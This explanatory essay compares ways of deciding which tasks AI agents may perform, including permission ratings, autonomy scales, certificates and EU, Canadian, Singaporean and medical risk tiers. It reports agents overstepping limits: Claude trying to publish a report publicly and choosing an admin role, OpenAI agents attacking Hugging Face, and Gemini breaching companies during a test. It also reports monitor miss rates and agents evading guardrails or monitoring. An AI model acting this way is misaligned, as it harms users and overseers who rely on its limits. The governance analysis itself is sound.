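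The draft's absolute limits rule out cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and the production of deepfakes, according to *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* (Сизов, 2026). Most of these have victims who can't be expected to consent, so the consent ground would often rule them out too.

Anthropic sets a narrower limit in Claude Code. It designed auto mode's automated check never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. Organisations can add rules that hold even when an employee asks for an exception. A user can still send the code, but only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally. A utility could treat its valves the same way by letting the agent prepare a disconnection that only an employee can carry out.

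Blocking an action usually doesn't mean abandoning the task. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The check stopped both actions, and each time Claude found a safer way or asked the user what to do.

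A check meant to always block certain actions can still miss some of them. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic's check missed 12% of the attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks covered more than the actions that the check should always block, and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different. Still, an operator who never wants an agent to do something should remove the agent's means of doing it as well as write a rule.

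### The case against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers would rule out building a whole type of agent, rather than rule out particular tasks. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take this position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, where they define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. They wrote the paper at Hugging Face, more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked the company.

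Mitchell and colleagues reviewed agent products and earlier research, listed 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and asked how each is affected as people hand over more control. Errors compound when an agent takes many steps. An agent with access to more systems can leak more information, and actions that seem safe individually can combine into something harmful. Developers can limit the damage if they control the code an agent can use, for example by blocking it from contacting third parties. But an agent that writes and runs new code might open security holes that nobody foresaw, or build a process that gets around its guardrails. They conclude that full autonomy has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit, and that agents under some human control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

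A false alarm in 1980 illustrates the danger. American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake.

The analysis is qualitative, so it doesn't show how much riskier each increase in autonomy is. There is also a tension in it, because Mitchell and colleagues say that agents become more helpful at every level of autonomy as they need less guidance, and this benefit seems to apply to the highest level too. They consider the view that highly autonomous AI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger, and answer that people should keep some control over it even then. That answer is fair if the benefits come from what the system can do and would remain if people could stop it.

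The strongest reply is that keeping a person in control doesn't always make an agent safer. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. What an agent has access to can also matter more than whether it writes code. A programming agent in a sealed environment with no network connection may write thousands of lines and harm nobody, while an agent that writes no code but has the utility's bank login could empty the account. Many useful programming agents run code they have just written, and an operator who refused them all would lose a lot for little extra safety.

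This reply is a good argument against banning agents that write and run code, but not for running them without limits. The automated check and the sealed environment are constraints that people chose and can change. Constraints also fail, as they did in Anthropic's supposedly offline security tests. The original argument therefore still supports a narrower rule that an operator shouldn't run an agent that can expand its own permissions, switch off its monitoring or prevent people from stopping it, because such an agent could remove any condition that a manager or panel attached to its work.

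### What refusal costs

Whether an operator should withhold a task from the agent depends on what would happen instead. Suppose 3,000 homes in the town have lead pipes, and staff need four months longer than the agent to rank them. If no digging starts until the list is ready, every home waits four more months, for a total of 1,000 extra household-years of drinking lead. Starting on the known lead pipes would avoid much of that exposure. Staff may also make the same mistakes as the agent. An operator who withholds a task should therefore write down who will do it, how long it will take and whether they are likely to do it better.

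Wrongful refusals are a problem too. Anthropic's automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls in its test. If those errors were independent, a harmless task of 125 calls would have a 39% chance of at least one wrongful block. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto included a denial of any kind, rightful or not, so the errors may cluster or the sessions may be shorter. Each block is usually a small nuisance because Claude looks for another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

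The larger danger is that annoyed users will turn the protection off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were leading its engineers to bypass checks entirely. These users were reacting to requests for approval. There is less evidence about refusals, but a refusal without a good reason is probably at least as irritating.

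A strict check can therefore be less safe than a lenient one. Imagine a strict check that misses 2% of harmful actions and a lenient one that misses 10%, and suppose that nobody turns off the lenient one. If a share x of users turn off the strict check, and their agents attempt harmful actions as often as everyone else's, the share of harmful actions that get through is

x + 0.02 × (1 − x).

This exceeds 10% once x is more than about 8%. An organisation can lock the setting, though some employees may then switch to an agent it doesn't know about.

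### A condition for refusal

The following test completes the permission rule. An operator should not give an agent a task in its proposed form if any of these is true:

1. The agent could remove its own limits or prevent people from stopping it.
2. A mistake could cause serious, irreversible harm, and no available check would catch it in time.
3. The task could seriously harm people, and nobody entitled to decide for them has agreed to it.
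4. The people affected have rejected the task, and nothing relevant has changed since.

The operator should apply the test before giving any permission, and again when the task or the agent changes. If the operator can't tell whether one of the first three conditions holds, it should pause the task while it finds out. An extended peer review can provide the agreement in the third condition, but only if the people who would bear the harm have a real say in it. Some uses are illegal regardless of the test's result.

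The words "in its proposed form" matter because a different design can often remove the problem.

| Proposed task | Why the operator should refuse | Version to consider instead |
|---|---|---|
| Close the valves of households that haven't paid | Nobody checks whether someone there has a medical need for water | An employee visits before closing any valve |
| Permanently delete duplicate pipe records | Nobody could find a wrong deletion afterwards | Move the records to an archive |
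| Attack a neighbouring utility's controls to learn about weaknesses in the town's own | The neighbour hasn't agreed | Attack an isolated copy |
| Let the agent grant itself whatever access it needs | No limit on the agent would hold | The agent asks an employee for access |

In the disconnection example, a manager who approved the agent's list would see the same billing records as the agent. Those records might not show that someone in the house is on home dialysis, which needs a reliable water supply. An employee who visited the house could find out. If the utility adds that visit, the task no longer fails the second condition and can go to the panel. The panel may still reject it, particularly if households behind on their bills hold enough of the seats.

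## Comparison with levels of autonomy

Once an operator has decided that an agent may do a task, someone still has to decide how the agent and its user will divide the work. Researchers have published many scales of autonomy for this, most with four to six levels. An operator could use such a scale instead of the two ratings, by choosing a fixed level for each agent. Or the operator could first work out a permission from the ratings, then choose a level to implement it.

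### What the scales measure

The idea of levels of autonomy is much older than AI agents. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and the Society of Automotive Engineers has six levels for self-driving cars. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the car levels to AI agents.

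Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, set this scale beside three others and explain how they differ.

| Scale | What the levels track | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How much the system does without oversight | Only what the person in charge dictates | Everything |
| Morris and colleagues (2023) | The AI's role | Tool | Autonomous agent |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The user's role | Operator | Observer |
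| OECD, an intergovernmental organisation | What a person does before the system acts | Decides whether to follow its advice | Nothing |

These differences are easy to miss because the scales share many terms. For example, the "consultant" is the AI on one scale and the user on another.

An agent that learns to ask for help could move up one autonomy scale and down another. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files, yet seemed to reach only L2 on Mirsky's 2025 scale from L0 to L5. To reach L3, an agent has to notice when a task is beyond it and hand over to a person. On the user-role scale, however, an agent that consults its user more has a lower level.

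### Five roles for the user

The user-role scale is the most useful to compare with the permission rule because it describes how people and agents share the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels.

| Level | User's role | Who plans | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user | Call on the agent, and approve anything it suggests |
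| L2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the agent's work or take it over |
| L3 | Consultant | Mostly the agent | Give feedback and request changes |
| L4 | Approver | The agent | Approve consequential actions and help when the agent is stuck |
| L5 | Observer | The agent | Read the logs and use an emergency off switch |

In the example used to illustrate the levels, a user asks for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools and request are the same at every level, and only the division of work changes.

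At L1, the user plans the research. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarises reports on request, and offers to complete code when the user starts analysing data. At L4, the user says beforehand which actions need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent then makes its own plan and picks the sources and datasets. It asks the user for passwords or access to analysis tools when it needs them, and confirms the format of the final report with the user.

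Feng and colleagues recommend L1 for high-stakes work that requires expertise, and L4 for work with many lower-stakes decisions. They think the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but that it may be justified in a closed environment or where a user's involvement would make the result worse. The permission rule's exception for brainstorming is similar to the closed-environment case, since it allows high uncertainty as long as the agent can't change anything.

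This advice mentions stakes but doesn't include a way to rate them. Feng and colleagues also leave open how an L4 agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval, which is most of the water utility's problem.

### Certificates and assisted evaluation

An outsider can test whether an agent behaves at its stated level. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, instructions, tools and environment. A government institute, nonprofit or company could issue it. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below that level, and the issuer would run its own private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new setting.

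They also sketch a test for finding an agent's level, which they call an assisted evaluation.

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks with no user. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at L5.
2. If it falls short, a user joins in, at first only to approve or reject actions (L4), then to give feedback as well (L3), and so on until the agent reaches the success rate.
3. The evaluators assign a level from the record of what the user did.

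The test fits awkwardly with the view that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. Suppose the required success rate is 90%, and an agent scores 70% alone, 82% with approvals and 93% with feedback. The test puts it at L3. If its developer then installs a better model that scores 91% alone, the test puts it at L5, although nobody has decided to give it more freedom. An agent can also fail the first round either because it lacks the skill or because it is waiting for an approval that its instructions require. The level alone doesn't show which reason applies, though the record should.

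An autonomy certificate wouldn't measure risk either, as Feng and colleagues partly recognise. They conclude that an L5 agent that can earn money on its own carries similar risks to an L4 agent that needs one simple approval to do so. Claude Code's users approve the great majority of individual permission prompts, so in practice the two levels may often differ only in that the user has to click to approve.

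### What an agent can do and what it may do

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) avoid the problem with assisted evaluation by using two scales. They compare an agent to an employee who could do a job unaided but still needs approval for it. They say the user-role scale describes people's roles clearly but has no procedure for assessing an agent's capability or the consequences of giving it more freedom.

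| Level | What the agent can do (C1 to C5) | What the agent may do (A1 to A5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return a result | Carry out one small task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Give advice, while people do everything else |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a defined task | Act under supervision, with a way to reverse or limit harm |
| 4 | Work out how to reach an open-ended goal | Act within limits set in advance, with no approval of each step |
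| 5 | Run a whole operation and adapt to changes | Make decisions under a policy, with no routine human involvement |

Their flowchart connects the scales.

1. Rate the agent's capability. This is the upper limit on what it may do, so a C4 agent can have at most A4.
2. Ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable.
3. If it isn't, go down a level and ask again.
4. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, redesign the application before using it.

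The last step closely resembles the refusal test, which likewise rejects a task "in its proposed form" and leaves room for a safer version.

One of ExxonMobil's agent systems finds and fixes gaps in data from drilling sensors. When someone makes a request, a supervising agent passes the work to specialised ones. One finds a gap, another checks the logs for the cause, and a third starts a job to fill it. Each specialist rates only C3, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because together the agents can pursue a goal that nobody has broken down for them. The company runs the system at A3. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data, waste computing power or introduce errors that nobody notices, so a person approves consequential actions and can reverse them.

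Another system helps engineers at oil and gas wells, who have about 20,000 written field reports to review each year. Zheng and colleagues rate it C3 but allow it only to advise (A2). People can check the data agent's work against other records, but advice about a well has no such independent check, and a mistake is hard to undo once the wrong equipment is underground.

The reasons for these decisions also affect the uncertainty and stakes ratings. Uncertainty depends partly on whether people can check an answer, and stakes depend partly on whether they can undo an action. Both ratings for the data agent would probably be medium, so the permission rule would also require sign-off.

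However, the flowchart depends on the question "Is the risk acceptable?", which ExxonMobil answers with its existing risk questionnaires. Zheng and colleagues define the allowed level by how much accountability the organisation is willing to assume. This standard makes sense for repairing the company's own data, but at the wells a wrong decision could injure workers, who may judge acceptable risk differently. The two examples show how the company applied the framework, but not whether it prevented harm.

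Moving an agent down the scale from A2 to A1 could also give it more power to change things, depending on the task. An agent at A1 may carry out a small task, while one at A2 may only advise.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates permission from autonomy, so an operator can let an agent take part in an action but restrict how independently it proceeds. The top level, A4, is for agents that can pass some of their authority to other agents. Delegation can matter a lot because the person who approved the first agent may know nothing about the others.

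### Two agents at the same level

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think an agent's autonomy alone isn't enough to decide how to govern it, so they also rate three other properties. Efficacy depends on how much the agent can change and where it acts. Goal complexity depends on how many subgoals it must balance, and generality on how many kinds of work it can do. Here are their ratings for four systems, all now rather old.

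| System | Autonomy (0–5) | Efficacy (0–5) | Goal complexity (0–5) | Generality (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy level, but the worst AlphaGo could do was lose a game, while Claude could operate a computer. An operator who looked only at the autonomy level might supervise them the same way.

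Efficacy is a little like stakes, and goal complexity bears on uncertainty, because people find it harder to verify that an agent has met a complicated goal. But efficacy measures the size of an agent's effects regardless of who wants them, and it is higher for agents that act physically than for those that act through people. A robot with a minor physical role, such as moving boxes in the utility's storeroom, would get a 3 for efficacy. So would the lead pipe agent, if one counts its impact as intermediate, because people carry out its ranking. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe these scores as a rough guide and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could improve them, but these additions would not show that the families disagree about who should come first.

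### An older model with similar criteria

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes a model close to the two ratings. The model was intended as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. It divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The pipe agent might gather and analyse records by itself, propose an order for the streets, and leave a manager to send the list to the contractor.

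Designers using this model first consider how automation would affect the people who work with it, since it changes their work as well as replacing some of it. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its decisions and actions could be.

Reliability corresponds to the lower part of the uncertainty axis, but is less helpful as uncertainty approaches ignorance. The cost of outcomes corresponds to severity, which is one part of decision stakes. This may be enough in a cockpit because the pilots and passengers all want to land safely. In the benefits office, people disagree about how much harm a wrongly stopped payment does, and the model has no procedure for deciding whose estimate to use.

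An operator could get much of the permission rule from Parasuraman and colleagues without using post-normal science. Automation could run alone where it is reliable and its mistakes have minor consequences, and a person could check the rest. Post-normal science adds the cases where the operator and its staff should not be the ones to decide.

### Matching permissions to levels

The table below matches the permission rule to the user-role levels. This matching is new, and Feng and colleagues didn't design their scale for it.

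| Permission | Example | Closest level | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | Correct street names | L4 with no approvals required, or L5 | At L5, staff who spot a mistake can only switch the agent off |
| Sign-off | Send a boil-water notice | L3 or L4, or L1 for close control | The approver may not be accountable, or even human |
| Extended peer review | Rank streets for lead pipe replacement | None | The residents aren't users |
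| Refusal | Close valves with no visit first | None | Even at L1, the agent helps with the task |

The second row fails partly because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. An L4 agent could get every approval from a second agent without any person seeing the request. The definition is reasonable for describing how agents work together, but another agent's approval isn't sign-off. Even a human user may be the wrong person to approve an action, for example when an employee asks an agent for a payment.

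Extended peer review has no matching level because a level describes how much a user is involved, while the framework is for deciding which people need to be involved and when. If the agent's autonomy were reduced from L5 to L1, a manager would plan the pipe ranking and the agent would only fetch records, but the families would have no more say than before.

Higher stakes do not always call for a lower level of autonomy. After approving the ranking, a panel might let the agent update the list unattended and have a manager release it, which is roughly L4. For the boil-water notice, the manager might prefer to write parts of the text and take over whenever the draft goes wrong, which is L2. The ranking would then run at the higher level even though its stakes are rated higher.

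Some scales include a veto option, which the permission rule lacks. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), a study of agents in cars, has a level at which the system goes ahead unless the user vetoes the action, and the OECD has a similar level. This could help with urgent tasks, such as when the utility's agent needs to close a valve on a burst main and gives an engineer two minutes to object. But the engineer may not object simply because they are asleep, so the absence of a veto shouldn't count as sign-off where the rule requires it.

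### The practical advantages of levels

The scales are much easier to use than the two ratings. A utility can write "no higher than L3" into a contract, and a tester can watch the agent to see whether it complies. No comparable test can show whether the utility has identified everyone who cares about the pipe ranking or judged their disagreement correctly. Two honest raters could easily differ over the stakes. They might also differ over a level, but they would at least be observing the same agent. Zheng and colleagues leave studying how raters differ over levels to future work.

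*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the user-role levels to assess the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, and requires stricter governance at higher levels. Safin and Balta adapt the levels for regulated organisations and add a second scale for how far an agent's actions can reach. Nobody appears to have adopted the permission rule, which is untested.

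The two approaches work well together if the operator uses the ratings first. The ratings determine who must approve the task, and those people can set a level of autonomy as one of their conditions. The panel for the pipe ranking might require L3 for the first six months and then L4, with a manager releasing each new list. An outside tester could then certify that the agent keeps to the level, so residents wouldn't have to inspect its software and the tester could do the job without deciding whose pipes come first.

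### One level for many tasks

A single autonomy level for a whole agent doesn't account for differences between its tasks. The utility's agent can both correct street names and draft boil-water notices. If the utility gives it L4 for everything, the notices may get too little attention, while L1 would require someone to supervise thousands of spelling corrections.

Several researchers have moved away from single levels for this reason. Darapaneni and colleagues want operators to choose autonomy separately for each class of task. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) divides agents' recorded actions into steps of increasing complexity and examines how autonomously agents can work at each level of complexity. This is useful evidence of capability, but there are simple tasks an agent shouldn't do alone, such as publishing staff salaries.

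*Towards Informed Autonomy Design* considers each function of an in-car agent using twelve characteristics, including safety risk, privacy, how long the function takes, and whether it could feel magical to the user. This is more detailed than the two ratings, but it is mostly about the person in the car. For instance, it defines increased safety as safety for the user or other occupants, which leaves out people outside the car, such as cyclists.

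### Autonomy that an agent earns

An agent's level can also change over time. The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Under its principle on human oversight, people should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. If an agent proves reliable, the operator can relax the approval requirements, so the agent earns autonomy instead of getting it by default. Developers should base these changes on performance data and not fix a level permanently.

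Adjusting an agent's autonomy as conditions change is sensible for frequent tasks with measurable errors. ExxonMobil could move its data agent from advice to supervised action as its tools for reversing mistakes improved, and move it back if conditions got worse. Zheng and colleagues point out that neither change would require a new capability rating.

But some tasks are too rare for an agent to gain much autonomy from its track record. To be 95% confident that the error rate for boil-water notices is below 1%, the utility would need about 300 notices in a row without a mistake. At six notices a year, that would take 50 years, and the model would change many times before then. Tests on simulated outbreaks could provide more cases, but the agent might not do as well in a real one. Whatever the results, the permission rule would still require the manager's approval, because the stakes would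 still be medium.

A good record is also weak evidence that people accept what the agent is doing. The companion report acknowledges that following all ten of its principles does not rule out harm to people who have no part in running the agent, and it calls for more research on this. The families waiting for new pipes are in that position. The utility could collect years of evidence that the agent applies its ranking formula correctly without learning that the families object to the formula.

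## Comparison with risk tiers in regulation

A risk tier is a legal or administrative class of uses that carries fixed duties. An operator may have to comply with it, whereas a scale of autonomy is optional. Suppose the benefits office's agent reads a claimant's file and recommends that a caseworker stop the payment for suspected fraud. The permission rule requires a review by claimants for this task, but the law may treat it differently. Depending on the country, the agent could fall under the European Union's AI Act, a Canadian directive or a Singaporean framework. A fourth scheme, for medical software, can't apply to welfare but resembles the two ratings more closely than the others do.

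### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has three levels of risk, according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026). The Act bans uses with unacceptable risk, imposes requirements on high-risk ones, and mostly encourages voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which resembles expected loss. But nobody has to calculate this for each system, because legislators assessed whole classes of use in advance and listed them.

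The list covers eight areas, such as policing, employment and essential services, and only specific uses within each area count as high-risk. One of these is a public authority's use of AI to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include an example close to the fraud task, in which a system flags benefit applications that may be fraudulent and a person then investigates. The system is high-risk because a flag can lead to a delay, suspension or refusal.

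Having a caseworker make the final decision doesn't lower the tier. According to the draft guidelines, the "only relevant determinant" is whether the system's intended purpose is on the list. A provider can claim an exemption if the system does only narrow procedural or preparatory work, or improves work a person has already finished, but not if it profiles people. For example, a chatbot that tells a caseworker an applicant's age can be exempt if the caseworker reviews the information. A chatbot that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk, even though the caseworker remains responsible for the decision.

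Human involvement is instead one of the duties that follow from the tier. Under Article 14 of the Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with suitable training and authority. These requirements resemble the conditions for sign-off, but Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and tired reviewers can fall far short of effective oversight.

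### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation and some kinds of social scoring |
| August 2, 2026 | Duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI; EU enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models |
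| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or of children |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses on the list, including human oversight |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

In December 2026, the benefits office's agent is in the high-risk tier, but none of that tier's duties apply yet. If the office starts using the agent before December 2027, it may have until August 2030 to comply, unless the agent's design changes significantly after the duties begin. Replacing the underlying model could well count as such a change. In the meantime, data protection law's limits on automated decisions still apply.

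The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions are broad enough to cover them, but describes the Commission's thinking as "only preliminary". The July regulation mentions agentic AI just once, in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems.

The rules for general-purpose models are more relevant to how agents behave. A model's autonomy and tool use can help determine whether it is classed as posing systemic risk, and providers of such models must manage that risk. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address threats such as loss of human control. But these duties apply to the company that makes the model, and are little help to a benefits office deciding which tasks to give its agent.

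### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal departments have had to rate automated decisions for longer. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive includes systems that only support a decision, so it would cover a federal department's AI agent that recommended stopping payments.

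The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* uses a questionnaire to set a system's tier. In 2024, it had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, covering the system's design, algorithm and data, the type of decision, and its impact. The answers produce a percentage score, and each range of scores corresponds to one of four tiers. A department can't lower a system's tier simply by carrying out the safeguards that the tier requires. It has to complete a new assessment with updated information.

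The table shows some of the requirements in the directive's 2023 version.

| Level | Typical effects of a decision | Expert peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | None | May be automated | None |
| II | Probably reversible and short-term | At least one expert | May be automated | None |
| III | Hard to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert | A person | The department's deputy head |
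| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board |

The directive would let the agent in the fraud task stop payments with no person involved if the task scores at level II, but at level III a person must make the final decision. The effects of a wrongly stopped payment are hard to assign to a level. The office can restore the money within weeks, which suggests level II, but a claimant who has lost a home in the meantime would choose level III or IV. Under the directive, the department settles this disagreement when it fills in the form.

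Evidence on how well departments comply is limited. They must publish each assessment before the system goes into use, so outsiders can check whether one exists, but they can't tell from the form whether the department answered the questions correctly. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document that does not represent the government's official view, lists peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges and risks. That suggests problems with both but doesn't show how often departments break the rules.

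### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and has no numbered tiers. An organisation considers how much harm its agent could do and how likely that harm is, then decides whether the use is suitable.

Several of the factors also appear in the two ratings. The possible harm depends on how much error the setting can tolerate, whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether its actions can be reversed. The likelihood of harm depends partly on the agent's autonomy and the complexity of the task. The organisation should then limit the agent's tools and choose points at which a person must approve its actions, especially those that are high-stakes or irreversible. The framework also warns that people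 may trust a system too much after it has worked well for a while.

A benefits office following this advice would probably have a caseworker approve each decision to stop a payment. But the office would decide for itself what counts as high stakes, and the framework would not require it to ask the claimants.

### The medical software matrix

The official scheme most similar to the 1993 diagram is a matrix that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published in 2014. Its axes are the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role of the software's output in the patient's care. The matrix sorts software into categories, with Category IV having the highest impact.

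| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that informs clinical management gives a doctor background information, while software that drives it guides the next step, for example by identifying early signs of a disease. The categories don't create legal duties, since each country's regulator decides what to require. In later guidance, the forum recommended that independent experts play a larger part in reviewing the evidence for software in the higher categories.

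The matrix doesn't cover welfare payments, but it can be applied by analogy. If losing an income is like having a serious condition, an agent that recommends stopping payments resembles software that drives clinical management, which would put it in category II. An agent that stopped the payments itself would be in category III. The matrix therefore puts an agent in a lower category when it leaves the last step to a person, which the EU's list doesn't do.

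That credit is reasonable if the person exercises real judgement. A doctor who examines the patient has information that the software lacks. But a caseworker who sees only the agent's summary may have nothing to add, so the recommendation might have nearly the same effect as a decision. For this reason, the EU's stricter treatment of recommendations seems better suited to welfare.

### Whether the tiers measure stakes or uncertainty

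The EU's list of high-risk uses sets tiers largely by stakes, and uncertainty enters mainly through duties such as testing and documentation. A benefits agent with a well-measured error rate is in the same tier as one that nobody has tested. The difference matters later, when the provider has to show that its system is accurate and well documented.

Once those later duties apply, uncertainty could keep an agent off the market, even though it wouldn't move the agent to another tier. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts after it goes into use and its provider has no way to trace the drift. An agent's behaviour may drift because it accumulates memories or finds new ways to use its tools, for example.

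The medical matrix also fits the expectation, since neither axis measures how well anyone understands the software. Canada's scheme fits less well. Its descriptions of the four levels mention only effects, but its questionnaire also covers the algorithm and data, so a system that is hard to understand can score higher. Singapore's framework doesn't fit at all, because autonomy and complexity affect the initial judgement about whether to use the agent.

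The tiers in the first three schemes therefore depend mainly on the possible effects, which aren't quite what Funtowicz and Ravetz meant by decision stakes. The official schemes account for how badly a decision could hurt someone and how long the harm would last, but not for whether the people involved want incompatible things. The closest they come is a passage in the EU's draft guidelines, which says that people who apply for benefits typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authorities. That is a reason to be careful with their cases whether or not they disagree with the office.

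The difference is easiest to see in tasks that are sensitive but uncontroversial.

| Task | Permission rule | EU AI Act, under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Format letters | Agent acts alone | Not high-risk |
| Draft eligibility decisions under a clear income limit | Sign-off | High-risk |
| Recommend stopping payments for suspected fraud | Extended peer review | High-risk |
| Rank streets for lead pipe replacement | Extended peer review | Unclear |

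The EU's list doesn't separate the second task from the third. It even covers systems that only grant benefits, partly because people who receive benefits by mistake may be asked to repay them.

The pipe ranking shows a gap in the other direction. The list includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water. The July regulation defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, or whose failure would endanger people. A ranking that leaves children drinking lead might qualify. But under the regulation's preamble, systems intended solely for purposes such as service efficiency do not have a safety function, and a utility could describe its ranking as a way to plan maintenance. The families' disagreement over who should come first does not affect whether the ranking counts as a safety component.

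Purpose is also a poor guide to what an agent might do that nobody intended. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that one of Google's Gemini models got into three real companies' systems during a security test, after guessing login details that it treated as within the test's scope. Regulators could hardly have predicted this from a list of intended uses. Legal experts are questioning how far the EU's powers extend in such cases.

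Some private schemes rate the agent itself instead. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* gives an agent a higher tier on some dimensions if it has long-term memory or directs fleets of other agents, and also covers whether harm could build up across sessions. These properties make an agent harder to predict whatever its purpose. A company could use such a scheme to help rate uncertainty, but would still have to ask separately who might object to the task.

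### Where affected people have a say

The "peer review" in Canada's directive is done by experts, who are peers in the traditional sense. A department can choose government specialists, university staff, researchers from a relevant non-governmental organisation, a contractor with suitable expertise or an official advisory board. It can also publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting reviewers. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department selects and contacts the reviewers itself.

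A researcher from a claimants' charity might speak for affected people, but nothing requires the department to pick one. In Funtowicz and Ravetz's terms, this arrangement is still in the middle zone, with extra specialists. As the impact rises, Canada sends the decision up the hierarchy, first to the deputy head and then to the Treasury Board, whereas under the permission rule it goes outside the organisation.

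The directive gives claimants some rights. Above the lowest level, the department has to tell them beforehand that a system will be involved and publish the expert review or a plain-language summary. Someone who loses a benefit should also receive an explanation and be told how to challenge the decision. These rights are valuable, and in some ways better than a seat on a panel, because every claimant has them, not just twenty. But they only let a person contest one result, so someone who thinks the agent is looking for the wrong signs of fraud has no formal way to say so before it starts.

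The AI Act is similar. Public bodies will have to assess the effects of most high-risk systems on people's rights before using them. The Act's preamble suggests they could involve representatives of the groups affected, but doesn't require this. The assessment also isn't compulsory for systems used in water supply and other critical infrastructure, so the families waiting for new pipes might be left out even if the ranking did count as high-risk.

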